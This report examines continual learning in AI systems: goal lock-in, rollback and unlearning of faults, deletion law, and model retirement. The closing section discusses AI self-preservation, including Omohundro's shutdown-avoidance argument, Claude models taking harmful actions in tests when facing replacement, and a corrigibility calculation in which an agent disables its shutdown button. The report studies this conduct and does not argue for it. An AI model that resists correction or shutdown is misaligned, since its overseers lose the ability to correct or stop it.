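**An institution could preserve its goals exactly.** Digital information can last indefinitely if someone keeps several copies and corrects any that differ from the majority. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a particular point between checks, the chance that at least two go wrong at that point is about three in a trillion. Because no written document covers every situation, the institution could also store a mind that understands the goals, such as an AI system or a detailed digital emulation of a person's brain, and run it when new problems arise to get advice.

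The arithmetic works only if errors in different copies are independent. A flaw present from the beginning would be in every copy, and error correction would preserve it. Even if the information stays intact, its meaning may be unclear later. Founders who wanted to protect "all citizens" might never have considered whether an AI system could be a citizen. The stored mind could answer, but someone would first have to explain a world it had never seen, and their explanation could affect its answer.

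**AI systems would pursue those goals faithfully.** The people who now run institutions bring their own interests to the work. Institutions could replace them with AGI systems that don't age, and regularly compare these systems with their original versions. This premise depends on solving the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Nobody has shown how to do this for systems as capable as the ones in the argument. Lock-in could still happen if alignment failed, because a system powerful enough to resist correction could preserve a goal that nobody had chosen.

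**Nobody would be able to overthrow the institution.** The report assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. AI systems could do the work of soldiers and police, so the institution would no longer need the loyalty of people in those jobs, and copies spread across space could survive a disaster in any one place. Much of the argument depends on the assumption that the major powers agree. If several independent powers remained, they could compete with the institution or attack it.

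The economist Robin Hanson objects to a similar argument by the philosopher William MacAskill. Hanson thinks that making a ruler immortal would not by itself keep the ruler's values stable. He also describes how values could become fixed without any central power, if competition gradually eliminated all but those that spread most successfully.

An institution would also need extraordinary reliability to last for the longest time spans. If its risk of failure were constant, an even chance of surviving a million years would require an annual risk of no more than about one in 1.4 million. Confirming such a low rate from its track record would take more than four million years without a failure, so its founders would have to rely on simulations and engineering arguments. For an even chance of lasting a century, however, the annual risk could be as high as 0.7%, and a century of harmful rule would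 be a catastrophe even if it eventually ended.

### Learning facts without changing goals

Accumulated data play a different role in each case. The loop described by Qiu and colleagues needs a model, or at least a lineage of models, that learns from users. The consultant's switching cost comes from what her assistant has stored about her. The argument about AGI depends on goals that don't change, so learning is as much a threat to this kind of lock-in as a cause of it.

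An institution that learned nothing would soon fail, much as the hospital's scan-reading model became unreliable when the scanners changed. Its AI systems would have to keep learning about technology, rivals and the people they governed without letting what they learned change their goals. It is unclear how well a capable system could do this, because new facts could prompt it to reorganize its values into a more consistent set.

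One way to avoid this would be to load a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision, brief it, and discard it afterwards. Changes would then not accumulate from one decision to the next. But a decision in the year 3000 might require an enormous briefing. The memory experiments on current models showed that added text alone can make a model less cautious, so even a fresh copy could reach conclusions that its designers would have rejected. Whoever wrote the briefing would also have much power over the result.

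Most of the methods that would help keep such an institution's goals fixed are ones that developers want for preventing drift. They include saving copies of the original system, regularly comparing the current system with them, and giving it core values that later learning can't easily alter. These methods are useful to a company that runs an assistant because the company can still revise the goals when it finds that they were wrong. If a government used them and allowed nobody to revise the goals, they would preserve any mistakes in those goals.

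## Correcting or rolling back a system that has learned

A company can return a system to an earlier saved state, but doing so erases everything the system has learned since, including anything useful. OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update was an easy case because the company still had a good version from only a few days earlier. A fault that has been in a system for months is harder to correct because later learning builds on the fault and people get used to it.

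### Five repairs

A company can repair such a system in five ways, each with its own losses.

| Repair | What the company does | What it loses | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting a memory | Erases an entry from the memory store | The entry | Notes and summaries that drew on it |
| Rollback | Restores a checkpoint from before the fault | Everything learned since then | Users' new habits and expectations |
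| Unlearning | Adjusts the weights to remove the influence of particular data | Some related knowledge or skill | Traces that later training can revive |
| Retraining without the bad data | Trains again, from the start or from a checkpoint | Time and computing power | The fault's influence on the rest of the data |
| Corrective training | Trains the current weights on examples of the right behaviour | Very little at first | The fault, wherever the examples don't reach |

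If the bookkeeper's assistant has stored the wrong start date for her financial year, deleting the entry solves the problem. A fault in the weights can't be deleted this way, so companies tend to try corrective training first, as Cursor did when Composer asked needless questions. But this can improve a model's test scores without removing the fault, as happened when Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into their model's training.

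*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a training text on AI systems that handle personal data, explains that full retraining costs more than small updates but can produce a model free of the biases that built up over earlier updates. Many organisations do both, retraining from scratch every month or year and making smaller updates when something is urgent. Full retraining removes a fault only if the developer has found the data that caused it, because a model retrained on the same records will probably learn the same fault.

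### A fault that nobody notices for 90 days

Suppose a retailer's customer-service assistant updates its weights every five hours, using customers' reactions as feedback. Just after day 60, the training data include conversations from a weekend promotion when staff gave refunds to anyone who asked, even without a receipt. Nobody has marked the batch as unusual, so the assistant begins to offer refunds without receipts all the time. The retailer finds out on day 150, after 720 updates.

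The retailer first has to work out when the fault began. If it saved a checkpoint after every update, and the fault has persisted since it appeared, the retailer can test the middle checkpoint, rule out half of the range and repeat. Ten tests are enough for 720 checkpoints. If each test took a day, the assistant would make another 48 updates during the search unless the retailer stopped it from learning. A habit that grew slowly would be harder to date, because the early checkpoints might show it only faintly.

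Restoring the day 60 checkpoint discards 432 updates, or 60% of what the assistant has learned. Only one of those updates contained the promotion. From the other 431, the assistant learned about new products, a change of delivery company and the complaints that followed.

The retailer could try to recover these lessons by starting from the old checkpoint and replaying the 431 harmless batches. But after day 60, customers were reacting to a faulty assistant. In the notation for the bank's forecasts, the recorded data come from *D*(*θ*), where *θ* is the faulty model. The retailer needs data from *D*(*θ*′), where *θ*′ is the model it would have had without the promotion, but those conversations never took place.

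Replaying the batches could bring the fault back. Some customers had learned to ask for refunds without receipts, and they rated the assistant highly when it agreed, so the supposedly harmless batches contain many highly rated examples of the fault. The retailer could remove every conversation about refunds, but then the assistant would have no recent examples of refunds handled properly.

Rollback also doesn't change what customers have learned to expect. Suppose that by day 150 the assistant grants 45% of requests for refunds without receipts, and 45% of customers expect it to. Rollback cuts the assistant's rate to 5%. If the assistant keeps learning, and each rate moves a tenth of the way towards the other every week, both converge on 25%, so half of the fault returns. If the retailer stops the assistant from learning, only the customers' rate moves, and it falls to about 10% after 20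 weeks. These rates are invented, but they show why a company might need to pause learning for some time after a rollback.

### Training in a way that allows deletion

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) explains why it is hard to remove the influence of one piece of data from a trained network. Each training update starts from the weights that earlier updates produced, so everything after a given example depends on it to some extent. No efficient calculation can measure that influence and subtract it. The paper sets a strict standard, usually called exact unlearning, which requires that training on some data and then unlearning it give the same distribution of models as training without it. The standard refers to a distribution because training is partly random. Retraining from the start without the data meets this standard, but it is slow.

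SISA training limits how much of the system any one training example can affect. The developer splits the data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. The developer also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves a checkpoint before each addition. When someone asks for their data to be deleted, the developer needs to retrain only one model, starting from the checkpoint saved before the slice containing that data was added.

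With 20 shards, a single request affects a twentieth of the data. The checkpoints save about a third of the work of retraining that shard on average, so the deletion takes roughly a thirtieth of the work of full retraining. The advantage shrinks when requests arrive together, because they affect more shards. Eight random requests fall into nearly seven different shards on average, and 39 fall into about 17. Using 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues found that unlearning was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight requests on a set of purchase records, 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers, and only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

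Each model in SISA sees only a fraction of the data, which can make it less accurate. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on the two simpler tasks but by more than 19 on ImageNet. Starting every model from one already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points, but SISA can't remove anything from that shared starting model.

The retailer's assistant resembles a single shard in which each five-hour batch is a slice, so returning to day 60 and replaying the other 431 batches would count as exact unlearning of the promotion. But exact unlearning assumes that the remaining data would have been the same without the deleted part. That is reasonable for a photograph in a fixed collection, but it fails for a system in a feedback loop. An exact method can remove the bad batch and still keep later data shaped by what customers learned from it.

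Developers can't apply a method like SISA to a large language model they have already trained in the usual way, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), specialists in machine learning, law and policy, point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Such methods are also very expensive at the scale of generative AI.

Most work on language models uses approximate unlearning, which adjusts the weights of the trained model. In gradient ascent, one of the simplest methods, the developer runs training in reverse on the unwanted data, so each step increases the model's error on them. The developer may also keep training on other data to protect the model's remaining abilities. Approximate unlearning takes much less computation than retraining, but it does not guarantee that the unwanted data no longer influence the model. Bogen and colleagues argue that most of these methods only make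 certain answers less likely and do not remove the underlying information.

### Whether removed knowledge comes back

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that further training on unrelated material often restores information that seemed to have been removed from a model, which suggests the information was never fully lost. A system that never stops training is especially exposed to this problem, because its ordinary training could undo the removal.

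*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test that Deeb and Roger introduced in 2024. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and checked whether the others returned. The retraining material didn't contain the other facts, so any that came back must have survived in the weights. Leading unlearning methods had recovery rates above 88%. The paper also cites findings that harmless training on unrelated tasks can undo unlearning.

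In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) investigated what kind of harmless training restores unlearned information. They took a model that had learned about 200 invented authors, made it unlearn ten of them, and then trained it further on one of two sets of questions. One set asked about the ten unlearned authors but never for their names. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the unlearned questions. The questions with the same wording brought back the forgotten names far more effectively. In one comparison, they did so after a few updates, while questions about the forgotten authors restored nothing. In a separate test, even filler text in mock Latin revived answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as passages about Harry Potter did.

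In ordinary use, an assistant receives many sentences with the same wording. If the retailer made its assistant unlearn one customer's address, thousands of other customers would keep typing theirs in much the same form. Yoon and colleagues suggest rewriting the unwanted material in many ways before unlearning it. In their experiments, this suppressed the recovery and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

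Later work has made unlearning more durable but has not solved the problem. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) adjusts each table of weights as a whole rather than entry by entry. When the researchers retrained the models on a tenth of the unlearned material, less of it returned than with the usual updates, whichever unlearning method they combined with theirs. A model that had never seen the material did not pick it up from the same training, and only their best combination came close to matching that model.

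*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) found that the total change in a model's weights is a poor guide to whether unlearning will last, because random damage also changes the weights a lot. Unlearning lasts better when it alters the weights that matter most for the unwanted data and spares those that matter for everything else.

A model can also resist relearning because it has become worse at learning in general. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports cases in which models that relearned equally little differed substantially in their ability to learn new tasks. Losing some of that ability might be acceptable in a frozen model, but not in an assistant that has to learn about next month's products. A test of unlearning for such systems should therefore measure both resistance to relearning and the ability to learn new tasks.

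Companies that control the weights have a simpler option, which is to reapply the unlearning after further training. None of the methods in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) survived further training, and after 200 training steps nearly all the removed knowledge was back. But the researchers could save the change to the weights that had caused the unlearning and add it again afterwards. This worked to some extent even on models that had trained directly on the removed material. The retailer could do the same after every update, but it would have to check that a change calculated for the weights on day 150 still worked months later. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot make anyone else repeat the step.

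### Removing data and preventing outputs

Even perfectly removing data from a model may not stop it from producing the content its developer wanted to eliminate. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with permissive licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse but did include people's own photographs of him, and the model can produce a close likeness of him. A model could likewise produce a deleted phone number from patterns in other numbers, or infer someone's illness from the records of similar people.

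Preventing a system from outputting data doesn't remove the data. A filter that blocks a customer's address has to contain the address, or at least some way of recognising it. Information removed from a model's weights can also return through the prompt, which researchers call "ununlearning". An assistant with a memory store could reintroduce a fact this way if the developer removed it from the weights but left a note of it in the store.

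The correction a company needs depends on its reason for acting. To stop losing money, the retailer could have its software check for a receipt before paying any refund, whatever the assistant has promised. That would take effect within hours and wouldn't change the weights. But if a customer has withdrawn permission to use her conversations, a filter doesn't solve the problem, even if the assistant never mentions her again.

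Removing data works worst on the faults that learning from users is most likely to cause. Bogen and colleagues stress that removal applies to separate pieces of data, such as a document or a photograph, and can't target a pattern that a model has learned across many of them. A model might grow more flattering because of a million ratings, each an honest report that somebody liked an answer, so there would be no particular bad rating to remove. Deleting all of them would also remove what the model had learned from them about being clear or polite.

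### What lies outside the model

Information spreads beyond the place where a system first stored it. Deleting the two severance emails, for example, would leave the assistant's rule about European staff in place, and nobody could then see what the rule was based on.

A system could delete everything that depends on a bad note only if it had a record of which notes it used to write each new one. Suppose one note in 100 is wrong and each new note draws on a single earlier one, chosen at random. As in the Pólya urn, the expected share of affected notes stays at 1%, so a store of 1,000 notes would contain ten affected notes on average. If each new note draws on two earlier ones, either can carry the error, and the expected share rises with every addition. After a few years, deleting every affected note might remove much of the store.

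Other models may also have learned from the system. If the retailer used the assistant's conversations from day 100 to train a smaller model for its telephone line, rolling back the assistant would not change what callers hear. The retailer would have to know that the second model existed and then choose among the same five repairs for it.

Software can also come to rely on a model's errors. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015), a paper by engineers at Google, describes one way this happens, which it calls a correction cascade. Instead of fixing a model, another team often trains a second one to adjust its output, and a third team may adjust the result again. Improving any one model in the chain can then make the whole system worse.

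For example, a model might overestimate delivery times by eight minutes, and an app might subtract eight minutes before showing customers the time. For a delivery that takes 30 minutes, the model predicts 38 and the app shows 30. If somebody fixes the model but not the app, the app shows 22.

Sculley and colleagues also describe undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. By day 150, the retailer's finance department might be forecasting its cash needs from the assistant's refunds. A rollback would suddenly make those forecasts wrong. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* advises organisations to map every application and process that uses a model's output before they switch it off, and the same map would help before a rollback. But such a map is likely to miss undeclared consumers. Restricting who can read the output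 would help more, because other teams would have to ask for access.

As with the hospital's scan-reading model, this kind of dependence doesn't require learning. Even if the delivery model were frozen, replacing it would still break the app.

### Orders to delete and orders to keep

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. It is still unclear how the right applies to a trained model. Bogen and colleagues think that requiring a company to destroy a whole model because one person asked would be an extreme reading, since the model also learned from thousands of other people. A company could collect requests and retrain the model for all of them together, but people would have to wait for their data to be removed.

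The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in an opinion on AI models that authorities can order a company to erase the part of a dataset that it used unlawfully (EDPB, 2024). If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided the measure is proportionate. When deciding what is proportionate, they can consider whether the company could fix the problem by retraining. A company with a checkpoint from before the unlawful data arrived would therefore be in a better position to keep its model.

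The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 30 October, acknowledge that with current technology personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a model after training. The draft counts this among the consequences for individuals that a company must weigh before it collects their data. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary, welcomes the admission but objects that the draft's requirements don't always take account of it. Still, if deletion is impractical later, it makes sense to put more of the burden on the decision to collect.

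In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021, it settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete those photos, along with any face-recognition models it had developed using users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms it had built on data from children who used its Kurbo app.

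Deleting a model stops a company from continuing to benefit from data it should never have had. The penalty is much heavier for a system that learns continually. If the retailer's batch from day 60 had been unlawful, every later version would derive from it, so an order covering all derived models could cover 432 updates because of one batch.

Courts can also require companies to keep data that their users want deleted. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in the copyright litigation between OpenAI and publishers including *The New York Times* ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers wanted the logs as evidence. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but under the order, a chat could disappear from a user's account while OpenAI kept a copy. The duty to preserve new logs ended that September, though OpenAI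 kept some it had already saved.

The order covered stored logs and didn't mean that ChatGPT would remember or learn from the deleted chats. But it showed that a delete button can't guarantee deletion, even when the software works as intended. If a company keeps years of conversations, a court can order it to preserve more of them, and a theft or disclosure could harm users more.

### Designing systems that can go back

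Developers can make correction easier by planning for it in advance. The simplest way is to keep what a system learns in text and save every version, as programmers do with code. Each note would have a date and a link to its sources, so an owner could see what changed in March, for example, and undo it. Saving only the changes takes little space. The main drawback is weaker performance, because some skills are hard to write down and current agents often use their notes badly. If developers build their tools around readable memory, though, it would become hard to abandon later, which would help keep systems correctable.

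Changes to weights are harder to reverse one at a time, even if the developer stores each one separately. In the earlier example, a model's tendency to flatter is one number that moves 2% of the way towards each new example. If a bad update raises the number by 0.2 and 431 others follow, less than a five-thousandth of the original effect is left, since 0.98⁴³¹ is about 0.0002. Subtracting the stored change of 0.2 would then push the number almost 0.2 too low. In a system that reinforces its own errors, the same subtraction would remove too little. The developer can be sure of the result only by undoing every update from the latest back to the bad one, which is a rollback.

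Snapshots, which are saved copies of the full state, make rollback possible, and they are affordable for a shared model. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so 864 copies would need about 121 terabytes. The retailer could cut this to about 130 copies and 18 terabytes by keeping every copy from the past week, one a day for the rest of the past three months, and one a week before that, but a rollback to an older date could then lose up to an extra week of learning. To resume training exactly where it stopped, the retailer would also have to save the training program's working data, which can be several times as large as the model.

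Snapshots would take more storage if each user had separate weights. With a million users and only 100 megabytes of weights per user, a single round of snapshots would fill 100 terabytes.

Staged release, in which a small group receives each version first, limits how many people a fault can reach. It works well for faults that appear quickly. If the retailer tested one version at a time and waited a week before each wider release, it could make only about 25 releases in 180 days, and a week might be too short to notice the refunds. Keeping a group on an old version would be more useful for repairs. If 1% of customers had used the original assistant throughout, their conversations would be a small sample of the history the retailer is missing, though an imperfect one, because those customers might hear about the easy refunds from friends.

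Keeping saved copies can conflict with the right to erasure. If a customer's conversation entered the training data on day 10 and she asks for its deletion on day 150, the conversation has influenced 672 of the retailer's 720 checkpoints. If the retailer deleted all 672, its latest remaining checkpoint would date from day 10. A report by the EDPB (2026) on the right to erasure suggests that companies may need more guidance on how to delete personal data even from ordinary back-ups, and how quickly. According to the EDPB's summary, national authorities also found that some companies responded to requests with ineffective anonymisation instead of deletion.

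A company can encrypt each person's notes in a memory store with a separate key and destroy the key when that person asks for deletion, which makes the notes unreadable in every back-up at once. This method does not work for model weights, because the data of millions of people has shaped them together. A company that wants to be able to roll back its model and also honour deletion requests therefore has a good reason to keep personal facts in the memory store and out of the training data.

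## Retiring a system that people depend on

Retiring a system means taking it out of service for good. Unlike a rollback, which leaves people with an earlier version of the same system, retirement means they have to use something else or do the work themselves. Drift and lock-in are less dangerous if a company can retire any system that goes wrong, because the harm can't continue indefinitely.

### What a retirement requires

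People who depend on a system need a substitute that does what they used it for, which may not be what its developer built it for. They also need enough notice to move their data and change their habits. Someone must also have the authority and a reason to switch the system off.

If a hospital retires its scan-reading model, it can buy another one, but it can go back to specialists only if it still has some who read scans unaided. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* therefore recommends planning a system's retirement when the system is first designed. It also advises telling everyone affected, partly because someone may rely on the system without its owners knowing.

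For critical systems, the chapter suggests running the old and new versions side by side for a short time. This reveals everyday differences but can easily miss rare ones. A four-week trial at a random time of year has only about a one in ten chance of overlapping with a task that takes one particular week, such as closing the bookkeeper's annual accounts.

The people who can retire a system often have different incentives from the people affected by the decision. The developer of a hosted assistant can save money by switching it off, but its users may want to keep it. The hospital can replace its own model, but it would have to pay now to prevent errors that may not appear for years.

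### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but soon brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested. Some people had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that users started petitions and that some called GPT-4o a best friend or a mirror of themselves because it often validated their choices.

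OpenAI (2026) gave a more practical account when it announced the second withdrawal on 29 January 2026. Some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas off GPT-4o, and preferred its warmth and conversational style. OpenAI had used their feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. With these improvements in place and only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o each day, it withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

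That figure may understate how popular GPT-4o was among the people who could still choose it. OpenAI didn't say whether the 0.1% was a share of all users or only of those with access. If it was a share of all users and one in 20 had a paid plan, about 2% of paying users were choosing the model each day. A daily count also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to the people who used it.

OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of the substitutes for GPT-4o, from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after it removed GPT-4o itself. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that old conversations now continue with later models, and that custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular purposes, move automatically to the closest equivalent. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until 3 April.

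GPT-4o also remained available through the API, which lets developers use a model in their own software. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o's remaining text versions leave the API. In December 2026, developers could therefore still use the model, but it was no longer available to people who used it only through ChatGPT.

There is some research on people's attachment to GPT-4o, but little on what happened to them after it was retired. Lai (2026), in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest against its retirement. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work, and others treated it as a companion. Lai also found that the loss of choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest. The posts can show why protesters objected, but not how common their feelings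 were among users.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The estimate covered the whole product and didn't measure the effect of losing a particular model. Keeping GPT-4o available might also have harmed people. In November 2025, seven lawsuits in California alleged that it had contributed to suicides and delusions. A company could test whether withdrawal helps or hurts users by randomly assigning retirement dates to groups of volunteers and comparing their wellbeing over several months.

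The August reversal is evidence that users' dependence can delay a system's retirement. But the delay lasted only about six months, and the second attempt succeeded after most users had moved to a newer model.

### Less than six months in ChatGPT

GPT-4o's long life in ChatGPT was unusual by 2026. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). In September, Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that the model's last day in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would be 14 October. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's notices, confirms the retirement on that date, 174 days after the release. API access did not change, and TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) found no shutdown date for GPT-5.5 in the API at the start of December.

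GPT-5.6 Sol arrived on 9 July and is due to be removed from ChatGPT's chat mode after 167 days. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), OpenAI generally plans to retire models that are two generations old, which frees computing power for newer ones. OpenAI therefore has an incentive to retire models even when nothing is wrong with them.

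The amount of notice varies widely:

| Model | Product | Announced in 2026 | Last day in 2026 | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 29 January | 13 February | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT | 28 May | 27 June | 30 days |
| o3 | ChatGPT | 28 May | 26 August | 90 days |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 31 July | 31 August | 31 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ChatGPT | 23 November | 23 December (planned) | 30 days |
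| GPT-5 | API | 11 June | 11 December (planned) | 6 months |

Paying customers sometimes get more time to switch models. According to CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*, paid users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months after GPT-5.5 Instant replaced it, but free users could not.

A month's notice is probably enough for someone who only asks one-off questions, but it could be too short for a company whose agents run unattended. Before GPT-5.4 left Codex, users had to update saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks, according to OpenAI's *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian version of its release notes. A task that runs once a quarter might not run during the notice period, so its owner could forget about it until it failed.

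Companies also differ in how they handle software that nobody has updated to use a newer model. After shutting down a model in its API, OpenAI returns an error to programs that request it. Google has begun sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash to newer models. Automatic rerouting keeps the software running, but its answers may change without anyone noticing, whereas an error stops the work and makes the problem obvious. For a long-lived agent that sends money or handles medical records, an error would usually be safer.

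OpenAI has repeatedly withdrawn models despite protests and threats to cancel subscriptions, which is evidence against the idea that popular AI systems become impossible to retire. But these models did not learn as people used them, many people shared each one, and OpenAI had a newer version ready. A system that had learned separately from each user would be harder to replace.

### When no successor has learned the same things

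A memory store can outlast the model that used it, but a company that has fine-tuned a model's weights can lose that work when the model is retired. TecAdmin reports that when OpenAI shuts down a model in the API, customers' fine-tuned versions stop working the same day. A company could train a new model on the same examples if it kept them, but the new model might behave differently.

Suppose a city's planning office has used an agent for ten years and wants to replace it. The agent updates its weights as officials correct its work, and it has learned that applications from one old district need an extra drainage check. Nobody wrote this down, and the official who made those corrections has retired. The office can compare the new agent with the old one on 500 past applications. If the two agree on 480, someone has to examine the other 20. In some of these, the old agent will have applied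 a useful rule that the new one lacks, and in others it will have repeated a mistake that the office has come to regard as normal.

Portable memory makes this easier if the knowledge exists as text. The old agent's notes might include the drainage check, and the new agent could do it from the first day. But retirement is also a chance to leave the old agent's errors behind, and people lose that chance if they copy its whole memory without checking it.

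Checking a personal assistant's 5,000 notes at ten seconds each would take its owner almost 14 hours. That is slightly more than the 13 hours the consultant in the earlier example would lose if the new assistant started with an empty memory. It would make more sense to import dated facts that link to their sources, such as appointments and promises, and leave out the old assistant's conclusions about what the owner wants. The new assistant could draw its own conclusions, though it might make the same mistakes from the same facts.

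Some of what people value in a system may not transfer as text. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発* reports that users objecting to GPT-5.6's retirement said moving documents and settings couldn't reproduce its conversational rhythm or the feel of writing with it. Some proposed keeping old models available with usage limits or for an extra fee. That would help people who need more time, but OpenAI would have to keep computing power available for each model.

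Another option is to keep the old system as a reference but stop it from changing. OpenAI is doing something similar with custom GPTs for Enterprise customers. In October 2026, it stopped most affected organisations from making new ones and directed them to a replacement tool. OpenAI's *ملاحظات الإصدار* (2026), the Arabic version of its release notes, explains that a custom GPT becomes read-only once an organisation has migrated it. The planning office could likewise stop its old agent from learning and, for a year, consult it when the new one met an unfamiliar case. The office would need the old model's weights, or a developer willing to keep running the model.

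### Software that stays for fifty years

People with the authority to replace a system may still fail to retire it if they have little incentive, as has happened with old government software. In 2019, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified the ten critical systems that most needed modernising. They were between 8 and 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run. Several used outdated programming languages or had known security weaknesses.

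The GAO looked for three things in each agency's modernisation plan: a timetable, a description of the work, and a decision about what to do with the old system. Only two of the ten agencies had plans with all three, and three had no documented plan. The federal government was spending about 80% of its technology budget on running and maintaining existing systems. Keeping an old system can seem cheaper each year even if replacing it would cost less over a decade.

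The planning office could end up in the same position, with an agent that mostly works and no convenient time to replace it. But the comparison is limited, because federal agencies can usually keep running an old program for as long as they can maintain it, while customers of a hosted model lose access when the developer withdraws it. Those customers are more likely to have a system retired too soon than too late.

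Old code is also easier to understand than a trained model. A programmer who knows COBOL, a business language from 1959, can read the instructions for calculating a pension and write the same rule in a newer language. The planning agent's weights may not contain the drainage check in a form anyone can read. An agent that keeps learning can also change while engineers build its replacement, whereas old code usually stays the same.

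Government software is a closer match for AI models that organisations run themselves. TecAdmin recommends self-hosting to people who want to avoid forced migrations, because a developer can't retire an openly available model running on someone else's server. An organisation could keep such a model for decades, even after the people who understood it had left. It would choose when to retire the model, without the pressure from a developer that makes hosted models turn over so quickly.

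### Preserving weights and interviewing models

Anthropic has made retirement less final by committing to preserve its models' weights for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, covers every publicly released model and models with significant internal use. Anthropic can still take a preserved model out of service. Storage is cheap, but Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number.

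Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences it expresses about future models. Anthropic did not commit to acting on those preferences. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave generally neutral answers about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who had come to value particular models.

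The company gave four reasons for the policy: some Claude models had taken harmful actions in test scenarios when they faced replacement, users miss models they value, researchers can still learn from old models, and models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. The interviews are weak evidence on the last point, because a model's answers about its retirement depend on how its developer trained it. Asking the same question in many ways would at least show whether the answers were stable.

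Anthropic later went further with Claude Opus 3. It retired the model in January 2026 but announced the next month that paying users could keep using it on Claude's website. It also gave Opus 3 a newsletter, after an interview in which the model expressed interest in sharing its writing. Anthropic presented this as an experiment and did not promise to do the same for every model. TecAdmin's calendar, compiled in November, listed 30 November as a tentative retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

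If a persistent assistant kept its memories in a separate store, preserving its weights wouldn't preserve most of what it had learned. An interview with the base model would also miss what each user's assistant had become. Saving every memory would mean keeping personal data after its original purpose had ended. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* advises treating even an archived model as carefully as the raw data unless its developer has checked that nobody can extract personal information from it.

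### Whether a system would avoid its own replacement

The obstacles to retirement have so far come from people and their arrangements, but Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a sufficiently advanced system could have its own reason to avoid being switched off. His example is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play if someone unplugs it, so preventing this serves its goal, even if it has no fear of death or instinct to survive.

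The same reasoning applies to changing a system's goals. Imagine that an assistant's only lasting goal is to keep its owner's inbox empty. It expects to succeed on 90% of days if it stays in service, and expects a successor with different priorities to succeed on 60%, so by its own standard, replacement makes the future worse. If it expected the successor to succeed on 95% of days, it would have a reason to welcome the replacement. If this reasoning is right, a system will protect its goal, and will protect itself only when that serves the goal.

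Preserving a system's weights would do little to remove its incentive to avoid shutdown, because a model in storage can't carry out its task, such as clearing an inbox. Preservation might help if the system valued its own existence or expected to be run again.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) asks how to design a system that cooperates when its developers try to correct it or shut it down, even though its goals may give it a reason not to. Suppose finishing a project is worth 10 to an agent and shutting down on request is worth 1. There is a 30% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects

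0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3.

If it can disable the button at a cost of 1, it can expect 9, so it does.

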